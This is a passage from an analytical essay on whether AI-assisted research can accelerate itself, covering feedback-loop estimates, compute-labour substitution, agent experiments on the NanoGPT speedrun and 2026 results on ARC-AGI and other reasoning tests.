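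Better surveys would ask about value instead of speed. METR recommends asking managers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools. But a survey can't show whether those judgements are right.

The most direct way to measure the speedup would be a trial on research itself. A company could give several teams the same problem, such as reducing the compute a small model needs to reach a fixed loss, and the same amount of compute for experiments. Half the teams, chosen at random, would work without AI. If those teams took ten weeks to match what the others achieved in one, the serial uplift on that problem would be ten. Fixing the problem in advance would prevent people from holding back the tasks that AI helps with most, and scoring teams on their results would prevent useless code from counting.

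Such a trial would be expensive because the teams without AI might need so long. It would also have to include problems where choosing the direction is the hard part, or it would overstate the uplift on research as a whole. But it wouldn't need to be very precise. Current estimates run from about 2 to 12, so even a result that could be off by a factor of 1.5 would rule out much of that range.

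## Whether research can outpace diminishing returns and limited compute

A speed-up in AI research can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI adds at least as much research effort as the next improvement requires. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for progress to accelerate by itself, and that recent points had each raised it by about 9%. Every number behind this comparison is uncertain, and some other published estimates would reverse the result.

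### What the next ECI point takes

Research effort here means human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute combined into one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points, so AI companies have needed about 15% more research effort for each point gained from better algorithms. For AI to maintain this pace without extra people or chips, each point gained must itself increase research effort by about 15%.

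The same reasoning as an inequality is a rearranged version of the earlier feedback condition:

$$r \times k \times u > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Since both triple each year, $r$ is 1. The number $k$ is the gain in ECI points when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. It is 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. The number $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

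To estimate $u$, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in spring 2026. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of nearly 0.6. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold uplift.

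### How the estimates of algorithmic progress change the threshold

Nobody outside the laboratories can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from the rise in capabilities that extra training compute doesn't explain, and their estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues took their threefold figure from a 2024 study of pretraining by Anson Ho and others. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold a year (Whitfill et al., 2025) and tenfold (Ho, 2026) for all of training, and Gundlach et al. (2025), who found slower progress at small scale than at large scale. Ho and colleagues later estimated a sixfold gain in the paper behind the ECI.

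If research effort triples every year and $k$ stays at 6.5, these estimates imply very different thresholds:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Pretraining, large scale | 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Pretraining, used in the calibration | 3-fold | 15% |
| All of training, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 13% |
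| All of training, from the ECI paper | 6-fold | 9% |
| All of training, 2026 | 10-fold | 7% |

The 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under the tenfold estimate, and almost exactly at the threshold under the sixfold estimate.

Some of these combinations are inconsistent, though. The best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year. If $k$ is 6.5, that gain requires effective compute to grow 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, efficiency would account for only the remaining twofold gain, which puts the threshold at 24%. Combining a high estimate of algorithmic progress from one study with a high $k$ from another makes the loop look stronger than the ECI trend allows.

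Parker Whitfill has raised selection bias as a further problem. A company that finds a better training method has more reason to pay for a large run with it. Because better methods and larger runs therefore tend to coincide, a statistical comparison can overstate the gains from compute and understate those from the method. True algorithmic progress would then be faster than the estimate.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

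If training compute has also *grown* more slowly than outsiders thought, better algorithms must have contributed more. If compute had doubled each year instead of growing 4.3-fold, efficiency would have grown about 4.3-fold a year, and the threshold would fall from 24% to 12%. But a low level of compute doesn't by itself show slow growth. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so cheap training runs don't mean that a laboratory could manage with few chips.

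### How much research effort an ECI point adds

Cunningham and colleagues consider $u$ the hardest of the three numbers to measure. The fourfold uplift behind their 9% came from a poll of staff, and they think it is very likely too high. It also applies only to labour, which is one of several inputs to research. In Greenblatt's model, a fourfold uplift to labour raises research effort only 2.1-fold. That is about 5% per ECI point, which gives a loop strength of 0.3.

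METR's survey of technical workers gives an even lower figure. Respondents' reported gain in value rose from 1.3 times to 2 times in a year. If the best models gained 14 points in that time, each point added about 3%, for a loop strength of 0.2. Most respondents didn't work at the companies with the best tools, so 0.2 is probably too low for Anthropic.

A second way to estimate $u$ is based on spending. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computation imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers to get the effect on research as a whole. If that share were 10%, one point would add at most 3% to research effort. For one point to add 15%, the share would have to be at least half.

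No company publishes that share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again. This growth is one of the reasons Cunningham and colleagues think $u$ is increasing. Another is that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use for research.

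Anthropic's staff polls don't clearly show a further increase in uplift per AECI point during 2026. Reported uplift rose from fourfold in March to about 12-fold in October. At the pace METR estimated, AECI would have risen by about 17 points in those seven months, which implies that uplift grew by about 7% per point, slightly less than before. The two polls were too informal to show a decline, but they are consistent with researchers getting faster mainly because the models were gaining points faster.

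### What a doubled pace changes

METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were rising about twice as fast came two months after the calibration. The finding doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's staff and compute were still growing. If outside inputs keep growing, a loop strength below 1 can raise the pace considerably and hold it at the higher level.

Suppose research inputs other than AI triple every year, training compute grows 4.3-fold, and each 1% gain in efficiency makes the next 0.6% harder, with a return to research of 1. AI then starts helping with a constant loop strength. The overall pace of progress, compared with no help from AI, becomes:

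| Loop strength | After 1 year | After 2 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.56 (the calibration) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 9.8 | No limit |

The long-run figure is $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the loop strength. The calibration's own value would raise the pace about 1.8-fold in the 20 months from February 2025 to October 2026. This is close to the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in METR's estimates, so the calibration needs no change to fit METR's result.

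The result makes the lowest estimates of loop strength harder to believe. A loop strength of 0.2 or 0.3 could hardly have produced a 1.7-fold speed-up so soon, though it could have come close to the 1.4-fold speed-up that remains if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute. A loop strength of 0.8 also fits METR's range, and it would eventually raise the pace to five times the old one without crossing the threshold.

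METR's result is also hard to use for a new estimate of the return to research. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives the right answer only when progress is steady. During an acceleration, effort may jump before its full effect on efficiency appears. According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind this isn't public.

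### Can labour replace compute?

Even a strong feedback loop would weaken if researchers, human or AI, ran out of compute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other. They looked at how compute per employee changed at four companies as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase would mean that the two substitute easily.

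The data cover Google DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, for a total of 27 company-years. In the first version of the analysis, the elasticity of substitution was 2.6, well above 1. This implies that if a laboratory's wages could buy ten times as much compute, it would use about 380 times as much compute per employee.

The second version assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Computation got cheaper, but those experiments grew so much that each one became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, apparently because they had no good substitute for it. The estimated elasticity was −0.1. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding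 researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

The two results imply opposite futures for a laboratory that has fully automated its research but can't get more chips. Better algorithms would let it run more AI researchers on the same hardware. With a return to research of 1 and a direct effect of past ideas of 0.4, Whitfill and Wu's conditions give these totals, where growth becomes explosive above 1:

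- Easy substitution gives 1.0, exactly on the borderline.
- An elasticity of 1, with a labour weight of 0.55, gives 0.73.
- Hard substitution gives 0.4, because the extra researchers soon stop mattering.

These totals count only the growing number of AI researchers. Researchers who also became more capable would add to the first two.

The data aren't enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Dividing research compute by training compute therefore gives the same number of large experiments for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

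The one-third ratio is doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated, in work Cunningham and colleagues cite, that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and training compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but if companies moved from mostly training to mostly experiments over those years, both results would be affected.

### Gains that need large models

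Better algorithms may depend on growing compute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* summarises experiments on algorithms introduced between 2012 and 2023, in which the efficiency gains grew as models used more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which capability $C$ depends on algorithmic quality $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

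Suppose capability is compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, and compute limits how much algorithmic quality can be used. If compute is 100 and algorithmic quality is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling algorithmic quality to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but further improvement in the algorithms adds nothing until compute grows. If compute then doubles to 200 and usable algorithmic quality also rises to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. Someone who saw only the years of growing compute would see rapid algorithmic progress and might expect it to continue on a fixed supply of chips.

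If many algorithmic gains need larger models, $k$ would also become unreliable when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much the ECI rises with training compute and assumed that it rises just as much with efficiency, and that assumption would then fail.

Cunningham and colleagues themselves offer a plausible reply. Researchers may have found methods for ever larger models because companies kept building them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get the most from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how productive that search would be, because the leading companies have never had to do it.

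### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows algorithmic progress on fixed hardware in unusual detail. Contributors try to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

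METR (2026) later estimated how much human labour this progress took. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. METR used an AI judge to estimate the hours behind the other records from their code, then raised those estimates because the judge had undercounted the contributors' time. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

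That price barely changed as training time fell from 3 minutes to about 1.5. This is surprising evidence against diminishing returns, which would normally make later gains more expensive. The contributors said good ideas were getting harder to find but their tools and intuitions were improving, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The longer history is less encouraging. Before the 19th record, each 1% improvement cost about $200, because contributors were mostly importing methods that others had already developed. The cost rose about 12-fold once they had to find more of the ideas themselves. METR doubts that the later stability in cost would hold over a wider range. Its estimates also leave out much of the time people spent reading, talking and thinking.

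The contributors spent only a few thousand dollars each on computing, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas. That makes sense when a full test takes under two minutes, but it is weak evidence about the bottleneck for ideas that must be tested on a model thousands of times as large.

### What agents could add

METR also had AI agents try to improve on the 78th record. Each of six models had up to $10,000 for its own running costs and for experiments on 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated price for human improvements, the same money spent on people would have made training about 4% faster.

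The agents did better than people at first. METR measures this lead with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same gain. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but these figures depend heavily on how much people must spend to make progress. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1% gain, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

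Much of the agents' work consisted of adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution, and the competition's maintainer described many of the agents' changes as fiddling with knobs. But the maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the chips. Experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs. METR thinks a better setup would make the agents cheaper to run but might not increase the total gain.

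Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but can reach only a fraction $\lambda$ of them, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all. After spending $x_A$ on agents and $x_H$ on people, the fraction of apples left is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

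where $r_A$ and $r_H$ are the rates at which agents and people find apples they can reach. If an agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those five times as fast as a person does, each would pick the following shares alone:

| Budget | Agent alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 39% |
| 1 | 30% | 63% |
| 2 | 30% | 86% |

The agent leads on small budgets, but doubling its budget from 1 to 2 adds almost nothing. A company does best by using agents for the easy gains and then switching to people. The people then make progress at the same proportional rate as before, so the agents cause a jump in progress but no lasting acceleration.

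A better model can find improvements that earlier models could not, which produces another jump. If new models arrive often enough, the jumps can look like smooth, faster progress. Whether this sustains itself depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current model's ability. Under Cunningham and Shetty's condition, doubling an agent's time horizon must let it find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's time horizon.

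The range of problems AI can solve can grow quickly. In April, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had been solving the easiest problems in a long list. In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The speedrun tests also used models from before the summer, working without people. A researcher who supplies the ideas and lets agents carry them out could achieve much more than either alone, a possibility the model excludes by design.

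A large improvement to one part of a process can have a small overall effect. Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, sped up an important part of the software for training Gemini by 23%, but Whitfill and Wu note that this reduced the model's training time by only 1%. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at finding ways to prompt a finished model than at improving pretraining.

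### If compute grows more slowly

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but shortages of electricity, money or public support could slow that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examined how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. In its model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Time horizons and compute had both grown exponentially at steady rates since 2019, and the model implies that if compute growth slows, time horizon growth slows in proportion.

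A calculation with recent rates shows how much depends on that link. It starts with compute growing 4.3-fold a year and time horizons doubling every four months. The last column instead assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year regardless of what happens to compute.

| Annual growth of compute | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute | Doubling time if algorithms don't |
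|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 2-fold | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 14 | 6.8 |
| No growth | Growth stops | 9.3 |

Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that last a working month requires about 3.4 doublings in task length, which would take just over a year at the current pace. If compute only doubled each year, it would take about 28 months in the first case and 19 in the second.

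The proportional model assumes that algorithms can't keep improving without more compute. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the model can't be used as evidence against one. Its forecast would be wrong if AI researchers found ways to learn much more from each experiment, as people who expect an explosion think they will.

### Data that would decide it

In September, Anthropic began publishing measurements of how it allocates compute. A series of such figures going back to 2024 would replace several of the guesses above. The most useful figures would be the shares of research spending that go to researchers, experiments and running AI agents, and the growth of each. The spending method implies a loop well below the threshold if agents still take up a small part of the budget, but the threshold could be close if they take up more than half.

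Companies could also measure algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes. Equal gains at every size would support the assumption behind the calibration and make continued progress on a fixed supply of chips more plausible. Gains that appeared only in the largest models would mean progress was likely to slow soon after compute growth did.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing whether labour can replace compute by giving research teams random amounts of each. This would be expensive with people, but a company could do it more cheaply by varying the number of AI agents. They also suggest surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

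Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change for that survey to be very useful. With equal weights on labour and compute, twice as many researchers using the same compute would produce 33% more research if labour were a poor substitute for compute (an elasticity of 0.5) and 46% more if it were a good one (an elasticity of 2). Managers could not reliably tell the difference. Ten times as many researchers would produce 1.8 times as much research in the first case and 4.3 times as much in the second. An experiment with AI agents could test a tenfold increase directly, and would be most informative if it included ideas that need large training runs.

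## Whether reasoning ability has levelled off in practice

If the reasoning ability of today's networks had levelled off, their scores should have stalled on problems that people find easy but that training data doesn't cover. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around such problems. The best models scored near zero in early attempts at the two newest versions, and now score near the maximum on both.

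### What the ARC-AGI tests ask

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the first grid contains several coloured objects and a framed rectangle with holes in it. The solver must cut away everything outside the frame, resize the objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another puzzle, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to work through the steps in order.

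Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people. Each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people, but only about two-thirds of individual attempts succeeded, so a typical person would score well below 100%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no rules and no stated goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out by trial and error how to move, what the guards do and where the patrols will be next.

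The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model gets roughly $(h/a)^2$, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that solved only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would score about 7%. The best model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

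### From near zero to near the maximum

ARC Prize tests commercial models on unpublished puzzles and games. In the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies between moves. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
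| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In May 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was under 5%, a level Chollet and colleagues treat as noise, so the test showed no clear sign of the ability it measures. Fourteen months later, the best score was above 90%.

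Progress on ARC-AGI-2 has been slow since July, mainly because there is so little left to gain. On the original ARC-AGI-1, ten entries in ARC Prize's results, from three companies, have exactly the same score of 98.5%. Scores that flatten near a test's maximum reflect its ceiling and can't show whether reasoning has stopped improving.

A better objection is that developers may have trained their models on this kind of puzzle. They can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize found a hint of this when Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours ARC-AGI uses, although its instructions hadn't mentioned the test or the colour code. Such preparation clearly helps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 36% on a public ARC-AGI-2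 leaderboard. o3 scored 3%, even though large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

High ARC-AGI-2 scores are therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning than they seem. But this does little to support an architectural ceiling, because a limit that goes away with practice must have come from the training.

ARC-AGI-3 was harder to prepare for. ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the 25 public ones and avoided similarities to existing video games. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. But in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

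### How the setup changes the score

The same network, with the same weights, produced both the 70.3% and the 100% scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the setup matters so much. In the official July setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well.

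OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material before it ran out of space. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

GPT-6 Astra's results in September followed the same pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
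|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning before each move helps a lot when the model can't access what it has already worked out, because it has to reconstruct the game each time. Otherwise, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Oddly, the model did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning in the standard setup, possibly because without reasoning it worked through more of the game in its visible replies, which that setup keeps.

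Which setup is fairer depends on what is being measured. ARC Prize believes that a future human-level AI should succeed in the standard setup, which also lets it compare companies on equal terms. That setup tests how well a model chooses what to write down, a useful skill in long projects. But the adapted setup is closer to the conditions human testers had, since they didn't forget their thoughts after every move. It is also the better test of a ceiling on reasoning, because a network that solves the games with its memory intact evidently can do the reasoning. The choice of setup doesn't affect the trend much, since even the standard score rose from under 1% to 70% in eight months. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released earlier in November than GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 81% in the standard setup.

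Other setups give the model a method as well as a memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, published in July by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a setup in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, with a second attempt at the games where it did badly. So the same model scored 13%, 38% or 95% depending on the software around it.

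The 95% is weaker evidence than the 38%, because people supplied a strategy suited to this kind of game and could study the public games while building it. ARC Prize has seen such strategies fail to transfer. Software that researchers had developed on three other games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

GPT-6 Astra solved the games in few actions, but its 99.9% score cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

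### Mathematics beyond the known answers

FrontierMath tests knowledge and reasoning together. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the test, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, so FrontierMath also has little room left to show improvement. It doesn't require a proof, though, so a model can sometimes reach the right answer through a good guess or an argument with a gap in it.

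Open problems are a stricter test, since there is no known solution for the model to remember. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any road network where closing a single road never cuts one place off from another, you can choose a set of round trips so that every road lies on exactly two of them. Checking millions of networks wouldn't prove this, so the model needed an argument that covers every possible network.

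The same model scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games that month. Much of the reason was that it kept losing track of its earlier reasoning, but someone who had only that score might reasonably have concluded that it couldn't reason about anything new.

The Riemann hypothesis also couldn't be settled by recall or by checking cases. It concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found all of them consistent with the hypothesis, but there are infinitely many, and in more than 160 years nobody had found an argument that covered the rest. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so it is hard to tell how much of the reasoning in the November proof was Claude's. The cycle double cover conjecture is a clearer example because OpenAI credits the solution to its model.

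Even if these proofs combine known techniques, and a proof checker makes it possible to try a huge number of combinations, choosing which techniques to combine is a large part of mathematical reasoning. Chollet complained in March that models were very bad at recombining what they knew. ARC Prize's organisers take a more sceptical view of what AI did in 2026. In Faisal's summary, they think it can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The proofs don't show whether AI can also invent the concepts that a new field needs.

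### Failures on easy questions

Models that prove theorems still make mistakes that look absurd. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants, that people can usually answer in about a minute. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues gave every question to each of 18 models six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

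| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter measure and scored 96% to 98% on single tries. The lower figure would matter much more to a business that wants to automate a simple task thousands of times a day.

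These numbers exaggerate how often models fail at simple things in general, because a question only got into the test if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong. On the original question in each group, one person answering once was right 91% of the time, so people made mistakes too. If their errors were random, they would get 16 such questions in a row right only 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how consistent they would be.

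The errors seem to come from something about particular questions more than from a missing ability to reason. A model that couldn't count objects, for example, should fail all four variants of a counting question. But among the 12 best models, most groups of four variants with any failure had only one troublesome question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question and rarely with the others.

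Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning does little to fix these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistent score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55%, but its score on vision questions fell only from 70% to 67%. A chain of thought depends on what the network picked up from the image, so a model that misses a partly hidden key will probably count the keys wrongly however long it reasons.

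New models are improving quickly on the strict vision measure, which could otherwise have been a good candidate for a plateau. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra and fails less than half as often. Claude Fable 5.2 did twice as well as Fable 5.1, also within three months.

### Changed questions and long tasks

Some wrong answers suggest that models rely on memory when they should be reasoning. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model either missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 percentage points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. At least part of their original scores must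 have come from recognising the questions. One of the six was DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, so the newest models may be less affected.

In earlier puzzle experiments, models struggled with long tasks because small slips added up. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 of these came from the smallest models. In 42 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer. The largest models rarely do this on short questions. ARC-AGI-3 tests them on longer tasks. Its games can run to hundreds of frames, and a mistake about the rules can spoil every later move. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors inevitably accumulate.

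The games also require some learning after training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does this entirely through notes. Its agents try a few moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files they can read later. The network's weights don't change during play. The system scored 76% on ARC-AGI-3, running an open Chinese model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its best result on ARC-AGI-2, where it ran on four smaller cards, was 87%.

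Notes are evidently enough to learn a game that takes a person up to about 20 minutes. They may not be enough for skills that people acquire over months of practice and can't easily put into words. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this, because its games are short and have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Which limit the results refute

A claim that AI has hit a limit in reasoning can be about the network alone, the network with chain of thought and tools, or the training method.

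The claim about the bare network still holds. As of March, the latest models still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 if they couldn't reason before answering. In Humanity's First Exam, turning off reasoning cut the consistent score of Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, from 45% to 8%. Both results fit the theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, though they don't prove that the number of layers is the cause. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off, but it could still write text between moves, so its score isn't a counterexample.

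A plateau near the 2025 level is no longer believable for networks that can write out their reasoning and use tools, because models have gone far past that level on unfamiliar puzzles, games and mathematics. There could still be a higher ceiling, but models' failures on simple pictures don't show where it would be.

Sceptics' strongest remaining argument concerns the training method. ARC Prize argued in March that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether their answers are right. Puzzle games and formal proofs provide that feedback, but choosing a research direction often doesn't. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise expects the model to do best where answers can be checked, and calls the robustness of its abilities the key question. He also sees the model's symbolic notes as vindication. They support his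 view that symbols are valuable, but the network wrote them itself, which counts against the idea that it can't handle abstract rules.

The leading companies disclose very little about their architectures, so it is difficult to say what any of this implies for the transformer in particular. Marcus complains that outsiders don't know much about how Astra works. If it contains an important component that ordinary transformers lack, its success wouldn't rule out a limit on ordinary transformers. Open models are more informative. The one Frieder used is at least a close relative of the standard transformer, since it relies on a form of attention that covers only part of the earlier text. It reached scores that no model had come near a year earlier.

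### What a real plateau would look like

In a real plateau, scores would stop well short of the maximum on a test that people can pass. The plateau would have to last through several generations of models from different companies, despite more compute, longer reasoning, good memory and training aimed at the weakness. For example, if scores stayed at 40% for 18 months while training compute grew 4.3-fold a year, a ninefold increase in compute would have produced no improvement. To attribute the plateau to the architecture, researchers would also need to train a model with a different architecture on the same data with the same compute and find that it scores much higher.

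None of the tests above meets that description now. The next candidate is ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports it will focus on tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones. A low score at launch would mean little, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 also began near zero. Scores a year or two later would be much more informative.

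## Whether new methods take over from those that level off

So far, developers have found a new source of progress each time an old one ran into diminishing returns. But this has happened only a few times, and no one knows when it will happen again.

### How S-curves add up

Suppose each new method eventually multiplies the time horizon by 8. Its gains follow an S-curve, with about three-quarters of them (counted in doublings) coming in the middle 12 months. If a new method reaches its midpoint every year, the horizon grows about eightfold a year, and the chart looks like a slightly bumpy exponential. Growth then depends on how often methods arrive and how much each one adds:

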